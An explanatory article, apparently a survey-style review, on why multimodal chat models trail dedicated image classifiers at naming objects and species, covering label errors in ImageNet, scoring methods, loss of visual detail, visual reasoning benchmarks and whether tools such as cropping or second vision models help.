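One explanation is that few training captions name the species. Yu and colleagues searched LLaVA's training data for the fine-grained categories and found almost none of them. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from nearly 90% for some bird species to about 30% for others, which is worse than guessing. After extra training with equal numbers of questions about every species, it did well on all of them, so the species were not too hard for it to learn. Yu and colleagues suspect that the unevenness came from the language model, whose training text covers some birds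 better than others.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how training on captioned pictures affects a model. They built a series of models, changing one part at a time:

| Change | Fine-grained accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training on captions | 52.8% |
| Connecting network trained on captions | 57.9% |
| Stronger language model | 63.0% |
| Stronger vision encoder | 68.0% |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% |

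Replacing web captions with detailed ones written by people made little difference. Qwen2-VL, which has the same encoder and a language model of the same family, scored 87.9%. Its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words and pictures), compared with a few hundred million in these experiments. Ghosh and colleagues think this difference in training data explains most of the remaining gap, but they did not have the resources to test it.

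Another explanation is that detail gets lost on the way from the picture to the language model. Yu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to LLaVA's image data before and after it passed through the connecting network. Accuracy on the Caltech birds fell from 79.8% to 73.2%, and the average drop over five test sets was 3.4 points. They blame captions that call a black-footed albatross just "a bird", which train the connecting network to ignore the differences between species. Retraining it on captions that named the exact category recovered 1.9 of the 6.6 points lost on birds and 2.6 of the 3.1 lost on dogs. The model's final answers improved less, by about one point.

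The encoder may not preserve some details. Yu and colleagues asked models about the parts of a bird that a field guide would mention. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified bill length correctly 86% of the time but tail shape only 23%. It scored 14 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on colours and 9 points higher on patterns, but its average for shapes was slightly lower.

The remaining explanation is that the information reaches the model but the model does not connect it with the right name. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) attributes chat models' poor results on FOCI, an earlier fine-grained test, to a weak connection between encoder and language model. The clearest evidence comes from specialised pictures. On a set of aircraft photographed from above, a simple classifier fitted to the encoder of Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, was right 96.0% of the time.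 The chat model got 71.3% of the multiple-choice questions right and 62.9% of the true-or-false ones. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of these aircraft, while the chat model relied on what it had already learned. Still, the encoder's output contained the features needed to tell the aircraft apart, and extra training on such pictures raised the chat models' scores substantially.

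The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer more than the picture does. Yu and colleagues added misleading remarks to questions about birds, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. The accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL fell from 71% to 29% on true-or-false questions and from 74% to 63% on multiple-choice questions.

### How to score "terrier"

Suppose a photograph shows a Norfolk terrier and a chat model answers "terrier". Yu and colleagues count a free answer as right if it contains the official name, so the answer gets no credit:

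| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Norfolk terrier" | right |
| "terrier" | wrong |
| "Norwich terrier" | wrong |
| "container ship" | wrong |
| "either a Norfolk terrier or a Norwich terrier" | right |

If a photo is labeled with a specific terrier breed, the answer "terrier" is true but scores zero, the same as "container ship". Under top-five scoring, a list of several terrier breeds gets full marks if it includes the right one, even though it does not decide between them. Other tests match a free answer to the closest name on the list, which could turn "terrier" into any of the terrier breeds.

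In 2012 Jia Deng and colleagues proposed giving partial credit according to how far an answer narrows things down. If the list has 1,000 categories and a correct answer leaves $n$ of them possible, its score is

$$\frac{\log_2(1000/n)}{\log_2 1000}$$

A correct answer can be scored by how far it narrows down ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An answer that leaves $n$ possible categories scores $\log(1000/n)/\log(1000)$, and a wrong answer scores 0. For a photo of a terrier, the exact breed scores 1, "terrier" leaves about 20 categories and scores 0.57, and "dog" leaves about 120 and scores 0.31. If a program is sure the dog is a terrier, it does better to say "terrier" than to guess the breed, unless it is more than about 57% sure of the breed.

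Lawrence and colleagues apply this approach to birds by adding up a model's probabilities for all the species in a genus and letting it answer with the genus when it is not confident enough of any one species. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy with precision, BioCLIP scored 68.9 and the best chat model 57.7. The chat models trail by less than their species scores suggest, because they are often right about the genus.

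### Objects that are not on the list

A dedicated classifier can only choose from its list, so it must give a wrong name to anything the list leaves out. ImageNet has a category for canoes but none for kayaks, and according to Kisel and colleagues, all 50 validation photographs labelled "canoe" show kayaks. The test therefore counts "canoe" as the correct answer for a kayak. OpenCLIP, which matches images to category names, chose this category for 48% of the photographs, and for all of them when the researchers changed its name to "kayak".

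Chat models can answer with a name that is not on ImageNet's list of categories, even when told not to. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of 31,250 validation photographs, and for 16.4% of those that annotators judged to fit no ImageNet category. For one photograph it answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet category. The official label was "breakwater", and the annotators had settled for "albatross" and "mountain".

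A common way to handle unknown species is to reject a classifier's answer if its probability falls below a threshold. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher threshold catches more unknown species but also rejects more photographs of known ones.

Chat models can decline to name a species, but seldom do so unprompted. RealBirdID includes 3,253 photographs that iNaturalist users could identify only to genus, because they needed to hear the bird's call, the view was blocked or the picture was poor. Many show crows or small flycatchers, some of which birdwatchers tell apart by voice. Qwen2.5-VL declined to name a species in about 15% of such cases when asked plainly, and in 67% when told to refuse if unsure. The models' confidence barely helped to separate these photographs from identifiable ones. When the open models did decline, they usually gave the quality of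 the picture as the reason and almost never mentioned the missing call.

DeepTaxon instead searches a collection of labelled photographs for the species that look most similar to the one in the new photograph, and shows a chat model up to four examples of each. The model compares them with the new photograph and either picks a species or answers that none of them matches. With a moderately long list, the right species was among the candidates more than 70% of the time, but it ranked first much less often, so a careful comparison could help. Wang and colleagues report gains both in naming known species and in spotting unknown ones. Anyone can add a species by adding labelled photographs of it to the collection.

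During training, Wang and colleagues counted "none of these" as correct whenever the search failed to retrieve the right species, even if the collection contained it. The answer therefore does not mean that the species is new to science.

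## Why do multimodal chat models trail dedicated image classifiers?

Chat models also trail on ImageNet's everyday categories. Even on Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, the chat model GPT-5.4 scored 14 points below the dedicated classifier EVA-02. The gap comes partly from how chat models process images and learn names for what they show, and partly from how researchers pose the question and score the answer.

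### From pixels to words

Most current vision encoders cut a picture into small squares called patches, as Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook. If the picture is $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, and each patch measures $P$ by $P$ pixels, the number of patches is

$$T = \frac{H}{P} \times \frac{W}{P}$$

One version of SigLIP 2, for example, splits pictures of 384 by 384 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The encoder turns these into a new list of numbers for the patch and passes all 576 lists through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each list with information from the others, so the list for a patch of brown fur can include information about the dog's ear a few patches away. The encoder outputs one list per patch, which Vo calls a visual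 token.

A language model also works on lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which a small connecting network converts each visual token to the length that the language model uses. The language model then receives the converted picture and the question as a single sequence. With the encoder above and the question "What is in the image?", the sequence has 576 entries for the picture and about six for the words.

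From this sequence the language model calculates a probability for every piece of text it knows, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For a picture $y$, the probability of an answer made of the pieces $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y)$$

Suppose a chat model is shown a photograph of a container ship. If it starts its answer with "container" with probability 0.3 and then continues with "ship" with probability 0.9, it answers "container ship" with probability 0.27. The other 0.73 goes to answers such as "ship", "cargo vessel" and "a large boat in a harbour", many of which are true. A dedicated classifier divides its probability among only its 1,000 class names.

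### Where detail can get lost

Some detail may be lost when the image is shrunk before it reaches the encoder. If a program shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 384, a bird 100 pixels wide becomes about 10 pixels wide, which is less than one patch. Many newer models accept larger pictures, but they then have more patches to process.

The encoder and the connecting network can lose more information, as the tests on bird species suggested. The encoder usually processes the picture only once. The language model can draw on different visual tokens as it writes its answer, but it cannot recover anything the encoder left out.

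### GPT-4V and LLaVA against CLIP

Zhang, Unell and colleagues compared chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA, with CLIP on ImageNet and other standard tests. The chat models scored far lower, which was surprising because many of them used CLIP as their vision encoder and added many more parameters.

Zhang, Unell and colleagues traced the problem mainly to training data. The chat model's internal representations contained the information needed to classify a picture, but the model could turn it into the right name only after seeing enough examples. The more often a category appeared in training, the better the model did on it. With enough classification data, a chat model matched the best dedicated classifiers, so the design itself does not prevent chat models from classifying well.

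Adding classification data to a chat model's training also helped it answer questions about the objects, improving its result on a test called ImageWikiQA by 11.8%. Zhang, Unell and colleagues made the test by having GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet's categories. Existing chat models did poorly on it, which the researchers attribute to the models' weakness at classification.

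These models are now old, and the tests made them look somewhat worse than they were. Older models could not take long prompts, so the researchers offered at most 100 category names at a time. They marked a free answer as right only if it contained the official name, so "passenger jet" would be marked wrong if the label was "airliner". They also tried restricting the model to names on the list, which prevents such mismatches in wording. But *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* notes that with 1,000 names this takes 1,000 times as long as letting the model answer directly.

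### One model, four scores

Later studies disagreed about how far chat models were behind. Some found them much worse than older vision models and others found them about level with models like CLIP. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the Prague group that later relabelled the whole validation set attributes much of the disagreement to the form of the test. The group tested five chat models from 2024 and 2025 in three formats:

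- **Free answer.** The model sees no list, only a few sample answers that show how specific to be.
- **Four choices.** The model picks from the right name and three wrong ones.
- **All 1,000 names.** The prompt contains every category name, and the model has to pick the one that best describes the main object.

The table shows GPT-4o's scores on the same 625 photographs, one per category, when the researchers changed only the answer options. Each score is the percentage of answers that matched the official labels.

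| Options offered | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Four, the wrong ones chosen at random | 99.6 |
| Four, the wrong ones similar in wording | 95.9 |
| Four, the wrong ones those that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one | 90.7 |
| All 1,000 names | 74.7 |

A model can therefore score in the nineties on multiple choice and still get a quarter of the photographs wrong on the full list. Random wrong options are easy to eliminate, such as "goldfish" for a photograph of a keyboard. Choosing wrong options with names similar to the correct one does not always make the test harder. The names closest to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", but those objects look nothing like a lens cap.

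Multiple choice also hides wrong labels. For 36 of the 625 photographs, the group's annotators settled on a single category that differed from the official label. When the alternatives were random, GPT-4o picked the official label for nearly all of these too, presumably because the other three options fit the photograph even less well.

In the remaining formats, a model can give an answer that is not on the list. Qwen3-VL, an open chat model, answered "camera lens" for a photograph labelled "lens cap", and ImageNet has no category for lenses. The Prague group used a text encoder like the one in CLIP to turn such answers into lists of numbers. A program compares each list with those of the 1,000 category names and chooses the nearest name. "Seagull" might become "albatross", for example.

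The next table gives accuracy in percent on 31,250 photographs, again with the official labels.

| Chat model | Free answer, mapped | All names, exact match | All names, mapped | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 26.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 5.3 |

Earlier studies found that free answers always score lower than answers from a list. Here LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better without a list, so the earlier result came at least partly from scoring answers by searching the text for the exact class name. For GPT-4o, the mapping turned about a quarter of the off-list answers into correct ones, which added only one point.

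Small changes in the setup affected scores as much as the choice of format did. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% on the full list when it received one photograph at a time and 27.2% when it received ten. Asking it for a category's number instead of its name reduced the 42.6% to 7.7%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL could handle ten photographs at once, but they scored 10 and 13 points higher, respectively, when all ten came from the same category, because they often gave every photograph in a batch the same label. The main results therefore use shuffled photographs.

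### New labels for 31,250 photographs

The group also relabelled the photographs, 50 from each of 625 categories. It kept the dog breeds but left out most wild animals, which only experts can label reliably. Annotators looked for every ImageNet category in each picture, and their tool showed them the 20 most likely categories according to other models.

| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
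|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the same as the official one | 16,177 | 51.8% |
| One valid label, different from the official one | 1,894 | 6.1% |
| Several valid labels, including the official one | 10,756 | 34.4% |
| Several valid labels, not including the official one | 1,078 | 3.4% |
| No valid label | 1,345 | 4.3% |

37.9% of the photographs have several valid labels. The group used multi-label accuracy, treated pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook" as the same category, and counted any answer as correct for photographs with no valid label.

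The next table compares the official labels with the new ones. Each chat model appears with the format that suited it best. The last column covers only the 16,177 photographs whose sole valid label is the official one.

| Model | Type | Official labels | New labels | One label, both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | chat, SigLIP encoder | 37.1 | 47.9 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | chat, SigLIP encoder | 62.0 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
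| InternVL3.5 | chat, own encoder | 64.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | chat, SigLIP 2 encoder | 68.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | chat, encoder undisclosed | 76.4 | 82.4 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP | matches pictures to text | 82.4 | 86.5 | 91.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | matches pictures to text | 83.3 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | dedicated classifier | 88.2 | 88.9 | 95.1 |
| EVA-02 | dedicated classifier | 90.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |

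GPT-4o gained 6 points and EVA-02 none, so the gap between them fell from about 14 points to 8. Models that had learned less from ImageNet's own labels gained more, which fits what the earlier audits found. On the 1,894 photographs where the annotators chose a single label different from ImageNet's, all the chat models except PaliGemma 2 matched the annotators' choice 37 to 39% of the time, compared with 27% for EVA-02.

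### What the new labels leave unexplained

Faulty labels cannot explain the gap in the last column of the table, because each of those 16,177 photographs has one right answer and the official label gives it. GPT-4o is still 10 points behind EVA-02 on them. Some of its misses are probably reasonable answers that the program mapped to the wrong category. But comparing Qwen3-VL with SigLIP 2, the kind of encoder it uses, shows that mapping errors are not the only loss. SigLIP 2 alone scored 92.0% on these photographs, and Qwen3-VL scored 77.8%. The encoder has an easier task, because it only ranks 1,000 given names. Even so, a 14-point loss between the encoder and the answer is in line with what Zhang, Unell and colleagues saw in 2024.

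PaliGemma 2's result is weaker evidence about its ability to recognize objects. Its prompts could not hold all 1,000 category names, and in the free-answer test the researchers used the standard request to describe the picture in English, which did not ask for a category.

The gap might shrink a little further with better labels. When annotators rechecked the labels of about 3,000 difficult photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 34% to 55%, which raised its accuracy on the whole set by about 2 points. But the annotators could see GPT-4o's answers, and the revised labels may have raised other models' scores too.

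The corrected labels of August 2026 also cut GPT-5.4's gap to EVA-02, from 19 points to 14 across all 50,000 validation photographs. This gap is wider than GPT-4o's, but that does not show the newer model is worse, because the smaller set used for GPT-4o left out the wild animals. For the two models, correcting the labels removes roughly a quarter to a half of the published gap, and the rest is a real difference in how often the models name the right category.

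### Tracing a rope

A model that named every object correctly could still fail at other visual tasks that people can do. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a test called ActiveVision from tasks that a person cannot solve at a glance. Its 17 kinds of task involve scanning a whole picture, following a path, or comparing details in different places. In one, the model has to follow a tangled rope from a green "S" to the far end and list the labelled points it passes. In another, it has to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view.

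A program draws each puzzle, so the right answer is known. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, for example by rendering tangled loops as ropes on driftwood. The released test has 85 puzzles, five of each kind, and an answer is correct only if it matches exactly.

Three people solved an average of 96.1% of the 85 puzzles, taking about half a minute on each. The best of six chat models, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved three. With so few puzzles, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, but the gap to people is far too large to be luck. The image generator could have spoiled some puzzles by moving a line or dropping a dot, but people would then have failed those too.

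Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per puzzle rose almost a hundredfold. When the models had to count, they counted too few, and the shortfall grew with the number of things in the picture. They usually went wrong within the first two steps of following a path, and no model completed any of the longer routes correctly across 18 test runs. When asked to find differences between two panels, they mostly answered that there were none.

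Exact matching is a harsh way to score, since a model that lists nine points on a rope correctly and misses the tenth gets no credit. However, the early errors on the paths suggest that the harsh scoring matters little. The pictures are also synthetic, so the scores do not directly predict how a model would do on images such as wiring diagrams or medical scans. Letting models write and run their own image-processing code raised the best score to 50.6%, still about half the human score.

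### Two more books on the shelf

In October 2026, the AI companies Scale AI and Elorian published Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what a viewer can work out from a scene without being shown it directly. One photograph shows a long shelf of law journals, and the models were asked whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered in all three attempts that there was too little space. Another photograph shows the wind blowing a striped flag towards the camera. All three models answered in every attempt that the wind was blowing from right to left.

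Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* from 3,466 questions that people had written about photographs and short videos. They removed questions that needed expert knowledge, questions that a close-up of the right spot would answer, and questions whose answers reviewers didn't unanimously agree on, which left 522. Models answer in their own words, and another AI model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a list of points, all of which must be right. Judges from two other companies agreed with Claude Opus 5 on more than 95% of answers.

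Twenty people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% without the pictures. The human score is high partly because the reviewers had removed every question on which they disagreed. That does not explain why the models do so much worse on the remaining questions.

Most of the failures had little to do with naming objects. Guo, Gu and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed about 20% to misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. A similar share came from overlooking a decisive clue, and others came from misjudging size, orientation, or whether two things that overlap in the picture actually touch. Only about 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right.

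Models are improving quickly on this test. Claude Opus scored 23.5% in version 4.8, 30.5% in version 5 and 44.6% in version 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon is now first on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, but it is effectively tied with GPT-6 Astra because the gap between them is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points on each score.

### Easy questions, repeated

Tests like these are designed to find what is hard for models, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a model fails on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, 24 November 2026) measures this with 544 prompts, some with pictures, that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

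The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same question. Among all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with questions about text or symbols.

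## Why do multimodal systems call tools or second vision models, and does it help?

Extra reasoning did little to reduce the visual mistakes in Google's test of easy questions, probably because it cannot recover detail that the encoder left out. Developers therefore let chat models act on the picture through tool calls, in which the model uses an outside program to do something, such as crop a photograph or run a script, and then receives the result. Sometimes the outside program is itself an image model, such as a classifier or a detector, which gives the chat model a second interpretation of the picture.

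### Which tool for which weakness

Lost detail is the easiest weakness to put in numbers. Suppose a phone takes a photograph 4,032 pixels wide, and the chat service shrinks it to 1,568 pixels before the encoder receives it. A shop sign 60 pixels wide in the original is then

$$60 \times \frac{1{,}568}{4{,}032} \approx 23 \text{ pixels}$$

wide. If the sign has ten letters, each one shrinks from 6 pixels to about 2, and nobody can read letters 2 pixels wide. A crop from the original file that is less than 1,568 pixels wide needs no shrinking, so the sign keeps all 60 pixels. The crop has to come from the original, because a crop from the shrunken copy would still contain only 23.

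Other weaknesses need other tools:

| Weakness | Tool | What the chat model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Small details | crop and zoom | an enlarged part of the original picture |
| Counting | detector or segmenter | a box or an outline for each object, which a script can count |
| Measuring | script | distances in pixels, converted to the scale in the picture |
| Naming species or products | dedicated classifier, image search | a ranked list of names, or similar pictures with labels |
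| Small print | text reader | the characters as text |
| Charts | chart parser | a table of the plotted numbers |
| Rotated or faint pictures | script | a turned or brightened copy |

A detector such as Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws a box around each object that matches it. A segmenter marks the pixels that belong to an object. Meta's SAM 3, from 2025, does this for every object that matches a short phrase, such as "coffee mug".

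Chat models can also draw boxes themselves, by writing out coordinates as text. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, explains that this goes wrong in crowded pictures because each object makes the answer longer, which raises the chance of a missed object, a duplicate or a wrong coordinate. But in tests by Skalski's company Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, OpenAI's detection score rose from 13.8 for GPT-5.5 to 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every object and penalises false boxes. Counting accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put boxes in seemingly random places, and OpenAI confirmed that it becomes less stable on pictures of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more. Skalski advises shrinking or cropping such pictures first.

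### One loop, from look to answer

Suppose someone uploads the street photograph and asks what the sign above the door says. A model with a cropping tool would take four steps.

1. It looks at the whole picture. The encoder turns the shrunken photograph into visual tokens, and the language model receives them together with the question and a short description of each tool.
2. It calls a tool. Instead of an answer, the model writes a line in a fixed format that contains the tool's name and the corners of the region to cut out, for instance a strip 400 pixels wide around the door.
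3. It reads the result. The software that runs the model, known as a harness, cuts the strip from the original file and enlarges it, say threefold. The encoder turns this new picture into visual tokens, and the harness adds them to the end of the sequence. The sign is now 180 pixels wide and covers about 11 patches of 16 pixels, compared with one or two before.
4. It answers, or it calls another tool and goes through the last two steps again.

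The model has to choose the region from the blurred overview, so it may crop the wrong place. It may also crop the right place and still misread it.

*VIALS-AA* (2026), a report by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows three models going through this loop on one picture, a photograph of a gel in which an electric current has separated proteins by weight. The models had to say which weight range spot 22 falls in, and the correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons.

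GPT-6 Astra made a copy of the picture four times as large, looked at it and gave the right answer in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, in 18 turns. It measured the reference bands at the side of the gel, drew guide lines, raised the contrast and calculated that the spot lay at about 48.7 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 pictures, with grids, guide lines and labelled pixels, but gave the wrong answer, 50 to 70 kilodaltons. It seems to have used the position of the printed number "22", which lies at about 53 kilodaltons, instead of the position of the faint spot the number points to.

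### From written programs to models that crop as they reason

In March 2023 Chenfei Wu and colleagues at Microsoft connected ChatGPT, which at the time took only text, to 22 image models. Their system, Visual ChatGPT, gave each picture a file name, which ChatGPT passed to the image models. ChatGPT then read the captions and answers they returned. In the same month Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick at Columbia University published ViperGPT, in which a language model answers a question about a picture by writing a short program. When asked how many muffins each child in a photograph could have if they shared fairly, it wrote a program that found the muffins and the children and divided the number of muffins by the number of children.

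In both systems, the language model never received the picture, so it could not catch the error when a detector missed a muffin. The approach is still useful because it lets strong text models work on visual questions. *SeeingEye* (2025), for example, pairs a text-only language model with a separate agent that processes the picture.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can crop, zoom and rotate an image in the middle of its reasoning, and the changed image goes back through the encoder. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes the choices that led to right answers more likely. Several groups then built small open models of the same kind, including DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3.

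Many current systems go further and give the model a computing environment where it can write and run its own scripts, so nobody has to predict which tools it will need. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical setup, in which the model gets the image files, Python with image-processing software, the text-recognition program Tesseract and an image viewer, and can take up to 100 turns.

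The harness can also help with memory. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a store of every earlier view of a game in its original form, which the model could retrieve and rearrange as it reasoned. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that scores how efficiently a player acts compared with people, this raised the model's score from 40.68 to 100. The model finished all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time.

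### When a second vision model raises accuracy

A dedicated classifier is better than a chat model at choosing among ImageNet's categories, so it seems sensible to let the chat model consult one. Whether this helps depends on how well the chat model handles disagreements. Suppose that the chat model is right on 76% of photographs, the classifier on 90%, and both on 72%. Out of 100 photographs:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
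|---|---|---|
| Chat model right | 72 | 4 |
| Chat model wrong | 18 | 6 |

If both are right, the pair is right, and if both are wrong, the pair is almost certainly wrong. On the other 22 photographs exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be how often the chat model sides with the right one there. The pair's accuracy in percent is then

$$72 + 22q$$

and it is higher than the classifier's 90% only if $q$ is greater than $18/22$, or about 0.82.

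| What the chat model does when the two disagree | $q$ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its own answer | 0.18 | 76% |
| Picks one at random | 0.50 | 83% |
| Always accepts the classifier's answer | 0.82 | 90% |
| Always picks the right one | 1.00 | 94% |

Choosing at random between the two models' answers is more accurate than using the chat model alone but less accurate than using the classifier alone. A chat model that accepts every answer from the classifier adds computation without improving accuracy. To do better than the classifier, the chat model must correct more mistakes than it introduces. If it fixes two of the classifier's four correctable mistakes, it can wrongly overrule the classifier on at most one of the 18 photographs where only the classifier is right.

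The required $q$ is lower when the two models make different mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on $0.76 \times 0.90 = 68.4\%$ of photographs. The chat model would then need a $q$ of only about 0.74, and a perfect judge could reach 97.6%. A second model therefore helps most when it works differently from the chat model and there is some sign of which to trust. The chat model should overrule the classifier on kayaks, because a classifier limited to ImageNet's labels can only call them canoes. It should also do so on domestic ferrets, because GPT-4o was always right about them and a second opinion from EVA-02 could only have done harm.

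Chat models may not be good at judging when a second vision model is wrong. In the tests on bird species, misleading remarks in the question easily swayed one model, and a wrong label from a second model could mislead it in the same way. OWLViz (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests the ability to combine looking at pictures with searching the web and using tools. People answered 69.2% of the questions correctly and the best chat model 26.6%. Systems that relied on a few separate vision models as tools did worse than that chat model.

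*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) gives evidence of how much a helper that makes no mistakes could add. It gave three chat models 209 visual puzzles, along with accurate written descriptions of the pictures that did not hint at the solutions. The weakest model, a version of LLaVA, gained 42 points on puzzles that ask for the next picture in a sequence. GPT-4o gained between 2 and 6 points, depending on the type of puzzle, and still got 10 to 17% wrong. It had already described 92% of the pictures correctly, so there was little for a helper to correct.

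Whether a tool helps also depends on the form of its output. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) argues that depth maps and outlines are a poor fit for a language model because they contain a mass of low-level data, while the model is built around words. It proposes rewriting each tool's output as a short text summary of what the tool found and where in the picture.

### The same models with and without tools

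The cleanest way to find out whether tools help is to test the same model with and without them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this with o3 on all 1,391 of their puzzles, which resemble the picture questions in an intelligence test. About 600 show real objects and scenes, and the rest show abstract shapes. With tools, o3 could run code to crop, zoom or rotate the picture. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

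| Type of puzzle | Real objects, no tools | Real objects, tools | Abstract, no tools | Abstract, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing a solid object | 48.6 | 96.4 | 23.8 | 35.2 |
| Rotated figures | 40.2 | 91.8 | 41.9 | 68.2 |
| Missing piece of a grid | 62.3 | 75.3 | 35.5 | 46.8 |
| Odd one out | 59.1 | 69.8 | 31.1 | 52.8 |
| Next in a sequence | 69.0 | 80.0 | 36.8 | 48.9 |
| Average | 55.8 | 82.7 | 33.8 | 50.4 |

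The largest gains came on rotated figures and solid objects. People averaged 97.7% on a sample of the puzzles with real objects and 90.3% on the abstract ones, so o3 with tools matched them only on solid objects in the real-object puzzles. On those puzzles, o3 with tools still outscored three leading 2026 models tested without tools, the best of which scored 78.2%. But on the abstract puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% without tools, well above o3's 50.4% with them.

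Code let o3 calculate and work in more steps as well as crop and rotate images, so the gains may not come from cropping or rotating. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say they measured the combined effect. Better perception would still leave some errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave wrong answers to about one in ten of the puzzles they described correctly.

Tools help even more with biologists' images. For *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), scientists wrote 161 questions about images they use at work, such as gels, microscope images and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA), and other experts checked the answers by answering each question independently. The next table compares models that answered immediately with the same models in a loop where they could write code to crop, enlarge and measure. Some models appear with two harnesses. The last column shows the number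 of tokens used with the loop divided by the number used without it.

| Model and harness | No tools | Tools | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | 182 times |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
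| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Without tools, 83 to 93% of each model's errors came from misreading the picture. The most common fault was miscounting, which made up 28 to 42% of all errors. When asked which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 units long, GLM-4.6V relied on the typical length of such features instead of measuring the map. A script can prevent this kind of mistake, and eight of the nine combinations of model and harness did much better with tools. The exception was GLM-4.6V, the weakest model, which did worse. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by nearly nine points, so a score with tools depends on the harness as well as the model.

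Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* reports less encouraging results. Experts wrote its 1,204 tasks, with 2,893 images from medicine, finance, sport and other fields. The details a model needs are often hidden, rotated or badly framed, as in Scale's examples of a blurred menu and a mirrored photograph. Models had six tools, including one for editing pictures, and could make up to 20 calls per task. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the experts marked as critical.

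In 2025, GPT-5 in its thinking mode did best of 16 models, passing 18.7% of the tasks, and 11 models passed fewer than 10%. Without tools, GPT-5's performance fell by 11 to 14%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7%. Scale Labs takes this rise as a sign that Gemini had not learned to use tools well, though a change that small could also be chance. The test was hard by design, since a task was included only if at least two of three strong models had failed it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since reached 44.8%.

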